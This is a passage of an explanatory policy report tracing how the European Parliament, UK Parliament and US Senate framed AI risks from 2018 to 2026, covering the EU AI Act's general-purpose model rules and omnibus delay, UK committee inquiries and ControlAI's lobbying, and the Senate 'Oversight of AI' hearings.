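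Rights appear throughout the report, sometimes in specific requests. Members asked for human oversight of medical decisions, independent checks for bias in health data, and a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. But they often presented rights as a way for Europe to compete. They argued that if the EU wrote the first good rules, other countries would follow them and citizens would trust AI enough to use it. Voss wrote that an approach based on European values would give Europe a "competitive edge" in setting global rules.

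Members' view of catastrophic risk was much like the one Tan Tieniu had expressed in Beijing in 2018. They wrote that many fears about AI rest on hypothetical concepts such as superintelligence, which might never be possible, whereas racial and sex discrimination was demonstrably happening already. They described current AI as a tool for clearly defined tasks, such as chess or image recognition. That description was already out of date, because GPT-3, which could translate, summarise and write simple code, had been available since 2020.

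Sovereignty is less prominent, and the sentence calling AI a "crucial component of European technological sovereignty" is in the part on military uses. Voss emphasised it more in the final debate, warning that Europe could resign itself to the status of "digital colonies", according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022). The full Parliament adopted the text on 3 May 2022, by 495 votes to 34 with 102 abstentions.

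### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission had proposed the AI Act a year earlier, in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, impose duties on "high-risk" ones such as selecting job applicants, and place few or no rules on most others. The Commission published its list of discriminatory uses before the special committee's hearing on bias and most of its other hearings, so the committee cannot have inspired the list. The committee's main link to the Act was through two of its members, Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, who became Parliament's lead negotiators on it.

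Sorting AI systems by use leaves a gap, because a **general-purpose model**, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has no single use to classify. It can do many tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. If a small company turned such a model into a tool for selecting job applicants, that company would carry all the duties, even though only the developer knew how the model was trained.

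Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, raised this gap in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. He spoke at a joint hearing of the committees responsible for the bill, on the internal market and on civil liberties, and asked them to bring general-purpose systems into the Act. The institute also spoke at *Developing Artificial Intelligence through the Single Market and vice versa*, a separate hearing organised by the EPP Group, Parliament's largest party group.

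The Council of member states addressed general-purpose systems before Parliament did. In November 2021 it circulated a draft that mentioned them, mainly to exempt them. The position it adopted in December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, included duties for general-purpose systems that others could use in high-risk ways, but left the details for later. Meanwhile, companies lobbied against strict duties. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

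The clearest sign that outside experts influenced Parliament came in spring 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tudorache, Benifei and ten other members replied in April with their own open letter. They considered parts of the institute's letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules specifically for foundation models, the term Parliament then used for large general-purpose models. They also asked the American president and the head of the Commission to call a summit.

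That same month Gebru and more than 50 other experts published a brief that made a similar request for a very different reason. They wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models because developers were already building bias and other harms into them, and could use standard disclaimers to pass responsibility to their customers. The present-harms and catastrophic-risk frames therefore led to the same demand, so Parliament's decision to meet it cannot show which frame persuaded members. The year's most famous warning, a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, was signed by hundreds of researchers and executives on 30 May, too late to influence the text the two committees had already voted on.

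### Parliament's position of June 2023

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It added an article on foundation models. Developers would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with independent experts involved;
- check their training data for bias and suitability;
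- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, cybersecurity and "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for how readily people can correct a system;
- save energy, keep technical documents for ten years and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to disclose that the output was AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of their copyrighted training material. These duties applied to foundation models of every size. Although the word corrigibility appears, the listed risks belong mostly to the present-harms frame, and loss of human control is not among them. Members also voted to ban all live facial recognition in public places.

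Two weeks later, over 150 European executives, from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault, protested in an open letter that the text would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct that companies would write themselves. France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Parliament's negotiators refused to drop binding rules, and the compromise of December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful. Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024.

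### Two kinds of rule in one law

Most of the Act addresses present harms. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains both the banned practices and the high-risk list. The bans include social scoring, systems that manipulate people into harming themselves, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and face databases that companies build by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The police may not use live facial recognition in public, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or stopping a terrorist attack. The Commission had proposed exceptions of this kind in 2021. Parliament voted to delete them in June 2023, and the Council defended them in the negotiations.

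High-risk uses are legal, but developers have to manage risks, test their data, keep records and allow human oversight. The list of high-risk uses covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

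In the chapter on general-purpose models, the duties depend on the model rather than its use. Every developer of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have further duties if their models pose **systemic risk**, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable models, with effects on health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread widely through the products built on them.

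A model falls into this group if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because abilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips working together at full speed would need less than twelve days.

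Once developers pass the threshold, or know that they will, they have two weeks to tell the Commission. They may argue that their model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists, and it can change the threshold. Developers of models in the group must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine developers who don't comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

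The threshold allows regulators to learn of a powerful model early, because developers know roughly how much computing they will use before training starts. But it measures computing rather than ability. As training methods improve, a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations, and the law may then miss a dangerous model unless the Commission names it individually. A badly trained model can also exceed the threshold without being capable of much.

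The introduction to the Act explains what lawmakers had in mind. Their examples of systemic risk include help with chemical and biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, models that copy themselves, and problems of human control. Discrimination and disinformation are on the same list. The catastrophic-risk frame thus has a place in a binding law, even though members had called such fears hypothetical two years earlier. Hearings explain only part of how it got there:

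| Part of the law | First version | Main pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Banned and high-risk uses | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Parliament and rights groups lengthened the list of bans; the Council kept police exceptions that Parliament had voted to delete |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Council drafts, 2021–2022 | Tegmark at the hearing of March 2022; ChatGPT; the open letters of spring 2023; Parliament's detailed article |
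| Extra duties above 10^25 operations | Negotiations of autumn 2023 | French, German and Italian resistance to duties for all; Parliament's refusal to accept voluntary codes |

Hearings probably mattered most in the second row, because Tegmark asked for a specific change before the public had heard of ChatGPT. But the Council had already taken up the subject, and Parliament wrote its detailed article only after ChatGPT and the letters had appeared. Parliament's June position did not include the threshold in the third row.

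### Sovereignty returns, 2025–2026

After the 2024 election, the argument about dependence became more prominent. In January 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution on technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure, drafted by Sarah Knafo, a French far-right member. Members said the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. They asked for European capacity in chips, cloud computing and AI, and for public buyers to favour European technology.

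The 80 per cent figure shows how the framing had shifted since 2022. The earlier count of eight companies among the top 200 measured Europe's place in a race, while the newer figure measures dependence, a worry that would remain even if no country were trying to overtake Europe. The figure also includes purchases from the United States, an ally. The proposed remedy resembles the domestic technology that Sun Ninghui had recommended to China's legislators in 2024, but the resolution is not binding and created no AI rules.

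On 18 March 2026 three other committees, including civil liberties, met specialists from the European Partnership for Democracy and the CyberPeace Institute, according to a programme from the European Parliament (2026). The discussion was part of the work on another non-binding report, on AI and the EU's institutions. On the same day the civil liberties and internal market committees voted on a bill that changed the law.

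### The digital omnibus

That bill was the **digital omnibus** on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Its official aims were to simplify the rules and cut costs. It followed a wider argument that regulation was holding back European companies, so it belongs to the opportunity and competition frames.

Companies are supposed to comply with the high-risk rules by following detailed technical standards, but the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, even if the standards were not ready.

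Members of the civil liberties committee had been uneasy since the autumn about reopening the Act. At a hearing on 26 January 2026, they asked Commission officials whether the proposal would bring the promised legal certainty and questioned them about the influence of large American technology companies, as Andrews reported in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and one of the two rapporteurs, said he would not act hastily, according to Szczepanski (2026) in *AI Act Omnibus*.

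A study commissioned by Parliament's internal market committee gave the sceptics some support. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026) examined the Commission's whole package, including its data protection changes, and separated administrative simplifications from changes of substance. According to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*, the study confirmed that the package tended to weaken European standards on data protection and the supervision of AI. Three weeks later the two lead committees approved the AI amendments by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The criticism had not turned members against a delay, perhaps because few of them wanted companies to face rules without standards.

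Parliament and the Council also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI tools that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A few weeks before the committee vote, there was a public outcry after users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, digitally undress real women in photographs. The timing suggests that the scandal contributed more to the ban than any expert's testimony.

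The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57. The 174 abstentions reported in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) suggest that many members were unhappy with the deal but did not want to stop it. The amendments took effect in late July, less than a week before the high-risk rules would have started.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
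|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission fines for developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudifying" tools | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
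| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus delayed the part of the Act that comes most directly from the present-harms frame and kept the timetable for the most powerful models. The missing standards explain this pattern better than sovereignty does. The duties for general-purpose models can operate without those standards because the Commission relies on a code of practice instead. Sovereignty is a weaker explanation because the developers of the most powerful models are mostly American, and the delay helps foreign sellers of high-risk systems as much as European ones.

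Critics disagree about whether the changes go too far. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, says they soften the Act for the benefit of industry. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly provide more time.

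The delay will help only if the standards are published. The first, on how companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026. The rest were still in development, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. By December 2026 the bans and the rules for general-purpose models applied, and the Commission could fine developers who broke them. The Act's main protections for people whom an algorithm unfairly rejects for a job or a loan will not apply for another year.

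## The UK Parliament: from doubt about catastrophe to calls for an AI bill, 2023–2026

In autumn 2023, while EU negotiators were settling the AI Act, two committees at Westminster were asking whether Britain needed an AI law too. The government had decided against one. Its March 2023 policy paper left AI to existing regulators, such as those for competition and data protection, and asked each to apply five non-binding principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. Both committees heard that AI might one day threaten human survival, but neither made that its main concern.

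### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is the result of an inquiry into the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Thirteen peers, with the Conservative Baroness Stowell as chair, heard 41 witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and visited Google and University College London. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised them. Sorted by employer, the witnesses were:

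| Employer | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 17 | Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, IBM, Stability AI |
| Government and regulators | 9 | The AI minister, the chief scientific adviser, the data protection regulator |
| Universities | 8 | Cambridge, Southampton, Berkeley, Columbia |
| Research institutes and similar bodies | 5 | Alan Turing Institute, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Trade associations | 2 | techUK, the Publishers Association |

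Companies were the largest group on the list. Google DeepMind and Microsoft warned about the security risks of powerful models that anyone can download, while Stability AI wanted the government to promote open competition. Publishers wanted payment from every company that had trained a model on their books. Nobody on the list represented a group that campaigns about extinction. The closest was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long argued that people could lose control of advanced AI.

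Russell sat on a panel with Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, and two witnesses from companies that deal with hacking and disinformation. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the chair first asked where language models belong in the debate between limited and existential risk. That wording presented the two as alternatives, although a technology can cause fraud now and much greater harm later.

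Blunsom saw no strong existential risk from language models. Russell said they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He thought a system would need to make and carry out long-term plans before it could overcome human resistance, and that current systems could not plan this way. He would not say with any certainty that researchers needed more than 20 years to solve this problem. The two answers are compatible because Blunsom was talking about the models of 2023 and Russell about what researchers might build with them.

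### Ranking the risks

The committee compared these different dangers using the scale in the government's National Risk Register, which sorts emergencies by deaths, injuries and cost. A "moderate" event kills between 41 and 200 people, while a "catastrophic" one kills more than 1,000 and costs tens of billions of pounds. Peers put existential risk, a global threat to human life, in a separate category.

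| Type of risk | Peers' judgement | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Easier hacking, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation | The most immediate, with minor to moderate effects | Faster work by government and industry |
| Catastrophic, such as a biological attack or failed infrastructure | Unlikely within three years, but possible | Mandatory safety tests and agreed warning signs |
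| Existential | Almost certain not to happen within three years, highly likely not within ten | Monitoring that does not distract from the rest |

The evidence for the first row was the most concrete. Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation firm Logically, estimated that Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 American election had cost at least 10 million dollars. He thought a private individual could now produce comparable material for 1,000 dollars. He also said that models' safeguards stopped only 15 per cent of requests for disinformation. Jain's company sells protection against this threat, so he had a reason to stress it, but the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, was also "extremely worried" about it. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group was less alarmed about hacking, saying that language models made attackers more efficient but had not given them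 radically new abilities.

The peers had less evidence about catastrophic risk. They cited research in which language models identified dangerous pathogens and suggested suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm, but noted that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a good laboratory. McLean told them that officials knew the warning signs of a pandemic but had no such list for AI. The peers called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to publish warning signs as an immediate priority.

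The committee's ranking of risks depended largely on the period it chose. In its call for evidence, it asked what should happen over the next one to three years, and few people who feared extinction expected it before 2027. Peers looked further ahead when they considered existential risk, citing surveys in which some industry respondents saw a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035. They accepted that the danger was not zero.

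The committee did not consider how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous loss. If the chance that AI kills everyone in Britain, about 68 million people, is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 6,800 deaths, several times the register's threshold for a catastrophe. In the committee's defence, nobody can tell a one-in-10,000 chance from one in ten million, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand is a poor guide to spending. But uncertainty that large is also a weak basis for calling concern about extinction "exaggerated", as the committee did in its summary.

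Peers were more concerned about catastrophe short of extinction. They wrote that relying on a few firms' voluntary commitments would be "naïve" and asked for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models. The committee asked for these tests even though it mostly rejected the catastrophic-risk frame, whose users are the ones who usually propose them.

Peers on the committee framed AI mainly as an opportunity. They thought ministers had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety" and wanted more money for computing, skills and university start-ups. They also raised sovereignty, warning that Britain could become strategically dependent on a few foreign technology companies, and asked ministers to study a sovereign language model for public services. Buying a finished model would be quick but would leave the supplier in control, while building one from scratch would be expensive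 and risky for a government. The committee saw a middle way in paying an outside developer to build a model that the state would run on its own secure computers. Epoch, a research organisation, estimated that the necessary infrastructure would cost $300 million to $600 million to build and maintain.

### Who gains from alarm

Much of the peers' doubt about catastrophe came from suspicion of those who warned of it. Several witnesses thought large AI developers could use talk of disaster to obtain rules that only they could afford to follow. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against "a government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, saw a "very serious danger" of **regulatory capture**, in which officials come to serve the companies they regulate, through lobbying or reliance on their expertise. The Open Markets Institute, which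 campaigns against monopolies, said dominant companies might distract policymakers with remote risks.

This argument explains why a company might exaggerate a danger, but the danger could still be real. It also applies to both sides, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which gain from light rules. Russell, who gave the committee its strongest warnings, works at a university.

Some evidence suggested that concern about AI safety had gained ground in government. In July 2023 ministers disbanded the AI Council, which had advised them on growth and adoption. In September they renamed their Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and disbanded the advisory board of a centre for data ethics. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and most of its work on public services had moved elsewhere. Wendy Hall, a professor at Southampton, told peers that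 the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. McLean replied that the government's work was still balanced and that only the public rhetoric had changed.

The taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had put money into companies in the field he now oversaw. He agreed to sell some holdings, and peers found no sign of a link between his investments and the change in policy. They objected that the terms and deadline of his agreement were not public, and recommended that people in such posts confirm publicly within six months that they have dealt with their conflicts of interest.

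### The government's reply

The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, replied on 17 April 2024, welcoming the peers' support but turning down or postponing most of the changes they wanted (Donelan, 2024).

| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models | Binding rules will "ultimately" be necessary, with no date |
| A sovereign language model | Not suitable at this stage, and perhaps not feasible |
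| More weight on opportunity | Policy is already balanced |
| A register of AI risks | In progress, covering both catastrophic and immediate risks |
| A definite answer on copyright, by law if necessary | Talks between AI companies and rights holders had failed, and no bill would follow yet |

The government had become less enthusiastic about the language model. Its minister had earlier told the committee that he saw the advantages "in principle" and would wait for evidence, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The government and peers held similar views on legislation. Peers also thought it too early for a law aimed only at language models, and Donelan wrote that the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks.

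Donelan admitted officials had found that businesses using AI could be legally responsible for faults that arose while someone else was training the model, and that it was hard to hold the developer to account. The admission became more important later. Max Tegmark had pointed out a similar gap to the European Parliament in 2022. Donelan promised a legal review and an update by the end of the year.

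Stowell's answer on 2 May shows that the committee cared most about copyright. She called the government's record on it "inadequate and deteriorating", according to the House of Lords press notice *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. The notice also refers to market competition in its headline but does not mention safety tests. Donelan wrote back on 16 May to defend what she called a balanced strategy. Six days later the prime minister called an election, which his party lost.

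### Twelve challenges in the Commons

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had begun its AI inquiry earlier, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In January 2023 two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, told the MPs that competition to build advanced AI resembled an arms race. Cohen also said that a system with superhuman abilities could kill everyone.

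The committee's interim report of August 2023 listed twelve challenges for anyone who wants to govern AI:

1. Bias against particular groups
2. Privacy
3. Misrepresentation, such as fake recordings of real people
4. Access to data, which a few organisations hold
5. Access to computing power
6. "Black box" systems that cannot explain their results
7. Whether developers should publish their models' code
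8. Copyright
9. Liability for harm
10. Employment
11. International coordination
12. Existential risk

The MPs listed existential risk last, after eleven other problems, most of which belong to the present-harms frame. They wrote that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that if this is possible, governance must protect national security. Unlike the Lords committee, they did not estimate a probability or call the concern exaggerated.

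The MPs went further than the peers on legislation. They asked the government to include a tightly focused AI bill in the King's Speech of November 2023, which sets out its programme for the year. They feared that other countries would adopt the European Union's rules as a model before Britain had any to offer. This argument was partly about competition and had little to do with extinction. The speech contained no such bill.

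Their final report, the House of Commons' *Governance of AI* (2024), was more cautious. The eleven MPs, led by the Conservative Greg Clark, now thought the government should be ready to legislate if existing law, regulators and voluntary promises were not enough. The report came out at the end of May, a few days after the election was called, so the ministers who should have replied were out of office within weeks.

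The incoming Labour government had promised more than either committee had requested in its final report. Its manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models and a ban on making sexually explicit deepfakes. The first promise came from the catastrophic-risk frame and the second from the present-harms frame, and their outcomes were very different.

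The Lords did not debate their committee's report until 21 November 2024. Stowell said the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities and that fear must not "dominate the conversation". She still wanted safety tests, but only for the largest and riskiest models. She also acknowledged progress on two requests: the government had taken up some of the committee's ideas on the risk register, and the department had published senior figures' conflicts of interest. The record, Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), shows that other peers now disagreed with her emphasis. Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it reported, called AI a possible but not imminent extinction risk that needed a regulatory response. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, objected to the reassurance about the next three years and recalled a conversation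 in the House with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns that AI could escape human control.

### Private briefings

By then parliamentarians were also hearing about extinction risk in private briefings, which the campaign group ControlAI began offering in the autumn of 2024. The group, whose backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Its campaigners approached members directly, as they also did in Washington before a private Senate briefing in September 2026.

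City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Tallinn among the group's supporters. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, describes the first months of briefings. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed over 70 parliamentarians from all parties, usually with a colleague. The campaigners explained the risk of extinction, with no opposing witness speaking, and then asked each member to sign a public statement.

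The signature mattered as much as the explanation because ControlAI wanted to create what it calls common knowledge. A member who privately worries about superintelligence may stay silent because colleagues might find the worry odd, but speaking up is easier if the names of people who share it are public. In the statement, reproduced in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and ask the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

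A later account, ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 first meetings. Campaigners spoke to parliamentarians directly in 126 of them and only to staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample and peers 35 per cent. Another 22 per cent sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which do not vote on bills at Westminster. ControlAI has since briefed more than 150 parliamentarians in total, as well as the Prime Minister's office. It also gave that office a complete draft bill, which parliamentary lawyers had helped to write.

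The list of supporters reached 125 by 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fortune (2026) reported that by July Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign.

There are good reasons not to read 125 signatures as 125 changed minds:

- The members who accept a meeting with a campaign group are probably more worried than those who ignore the email.
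- Nobody recorded what the signatories believed before the meeting. Knight and Strasburger were voicing similar fears in the chamber in the campaign's first weeks.
- Labour had promised binding regulation before ControlAI held its first briefing. A Labour member who signed was endorsing party policy.
- A signature does not commit anyone to vote against their party, and the two Houses have well over 1,000 members between them.
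- Most of the figures come from the campaign, which has an interest in looking effective.

Viscount Camrose was the AI minister who gave evidence to the Lords inquiry, in a government that refused to set a date for binding rules. He later signed a statement demanding them. He was in opposition by then, where such a demand is easier to make, but his public position did change. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* also lists two Lords debates and a cross-party amendment in the Commons. The subject had reached the floor of both Houses, but no government bill resulted. When the number of supporters passed 100, the technology department answered that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

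### The human rights committee's call for a bill

Meanwhile, committees kept collecting evidence about present harms. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in banking and insurance, after reading 84 submissions and writing to six large AI and cloud companies. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee found significant risks to consumers and financial stability, and asked whether regulators were doing enough.

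The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which asked for a general law, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee has six members from each House, of whom six are Labour, three Conservative, two Liberal Democrat and one independent. At the last oral session of its inquiry, members questioned Microsoft and Meta, and then the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript). They had already heard from Google. All three companies had also given evidence to the Lords inquiry, so hearing from different companies does not explain why the two inquiries reached different conclusions.

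The human rights committee asked whether somebody whom an AI system has wronged can find out, prove it and get a remedy, whereas the peers of 2024 had asked what language models might do in three years, good or bad. The committee found problems at each stage of a system's life. Regulators have little say over design and testing before a product goes on sale. Once an organisation uses the product, the people affected may not know that a decision involved AI, and a human supervisor may not catch its mistakes. When harm occurs, it is unclear who is liable.

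A program might reject a woman's job application. Her employer-to-be bought it from a software firm, which built it on a third company's general-purpose model. She can use equality law if she suspects discrimination, and data protection law if she suspects misuse of her records. But each law has its own regulator, no regulator oversees AI as a whole, and the flaw may lie in training data that neither she nor the employer has seen. Donelan had admitted this problem in 2024 but had not solved it.

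In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said that no country's current approach to AI, nor the European Union's, was "fit for purpose". He said Britain needed a law covering the entire supply chain and a single regulator with enforcement powers. He also wanted the rules to be proportionate and focus on the riskiest uses, since AI could protect rights as well as harm them.

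The committee made 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). They include a duty to check for harm to human rights, for both developers and the organisations that use their products, and a ban on software that claims to infer people's emotions. The EU bans such software only at work and in schools.

### One name for different laws

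By 2026, people calling for "an AI bill" wanted quite different laws. The longest-running proposal is a private member's bill, introduced by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes without government support. It would create an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Holmes (2026) complains that governments since 2016 have left the work to regulators who lack the capacity and tools to do it. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, another peer suggested that a committee of both Houses should first take evidence on such a bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

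| Proposal | Main frame | What it would cover | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes's bill | Present harms | AI across the economy | Passed the Lords in May 2024 and lapsed at the election; he introduced it again in 2025, but it has not become law |
| Labour's manifesto promise | Catastrophic risk | The few companies with the most powerful models | No government bill |
| ControlAI's draft | Catastrophic risk | The most powerful systems | Presented to the Prime Minister's office |
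| Human rights committee's proposal | Present harms | The whole supply chain, under one regulator | No government bill |

Supporters of one proposal could reasonably oppose another. A law that covers only a handful of developers would do little for rejected job applicants, and a regulator busy with recruitment software and welfare decisions might have few people who understand how a model could escape control. A broad coalition for "regulation" can be weaker than it looks, because ministers who decide to act will have to disappoint some of its members.

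### Burnham's speech

By convention, ministers should have replied to the human rights committee by mid-November 2026, but no formal reply is known from before early December. The closest thing to a reply was a speech on 30 November by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Burnham mainly framed AI as a catastrophic risk. He said the world might be close to AI that improves itself without human direction, and he called on governments to agree that people must always stay in control. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and the use of AI for public benefit. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

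Burnham did not promise a bill. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before British legislation. One argument for that order is that most of the companies building the strongest models are American or Chinese, and a British law could reach them only through what they sell or do in Britain. A developer that disliked the rules might release its product elsewhere.

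However, G20 agreements are usually voluntary and can take years, and the group includes governments with very different views of regulation. The European Union had also shown that one jurisdiction can set duties for foreign developers if its market is large enough, although Britain's is much smaller. The British government had rejected Burnham's order of events in 2024, when Donelan agreed with the Lords committee that ministers "should not delay domestic action while awaiting international consensus".

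ControlAI may have influenced the speech, since its staff had briefed the Prime Minister's office and Burnham spoke of losing control. The timing fits, but he had many other sources for the idea, including AI companies and his own officials. He also put off the campaign's specific request, a British law on the most powerful systems.

### What Parliament has enacted

No British statute deals with AI in general or with the most powerful models. The government has said since 2024 that it intends to legislate for those models, but it had not introduced a bill by 22 September 2026 (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*).

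Parliament has passed narrower rules. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets conditions for self-driving cars. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes social media companies responsible for removing illegal content, whether a person or a machine made it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, which fulfilled the second of Labour's two manifesto promises on AI.

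That same Act loosened the limits on decisions made by computers without human involvement, moving away from what the human rights committee later requested. In 2023, Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, had warned the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that a similar change in an earlier bill, which later lapsed at the election, would weaken people's right to contest AI decisions.

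The longest fight over the 2025 Act was about copyright, the issue on which the Lords committee had pressed ministers hardest. Peers voted several times to make AI companies disclose which protected works they had used in training, and the Commons removed the requirement each time. On copyright, the final text requires the government only to publish reports.

Developers have no legal duty to let the state test advanced models before release. The AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, examines new models when the companies agree.

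## The US Senate, 2023–2024: the "Oversight of AI" hearings and the closed forums

The US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. The first took place three months before the Commons committee in London put existential risk last on its list of twelve challenges. The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said at the outset that the aim was to write the rules for AI. He worked closely on the series with Josh Hawley, the senior Republican.

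| Hearing | Date | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| Principles for regulation | 25 July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| Legislating on AI | 12 September 2023 | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
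| The future of journalism | 10 January 2024 | Two media lobbyists, the head of Condé Nast and a journalism professor |
| Election deepfakes | 16 April 2024 | New Hampshire's secretary of state and the heads of three companies that make or detect synthetic media |
| Insiders' perspectives | 17 September 2024 | Helen Toner and William Saunders (both formerly of OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly of Google), David Evan Harris (Berkeley) |

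Most of the ideas that later appeared in bills came from the May and July 2023 hearings. The May panel disagreed about what Congress should do, while the July panel agreed on nearly everything, including that AI might one day threaten all of humanity.

### May 2023: a licence, a review or a lawsuit

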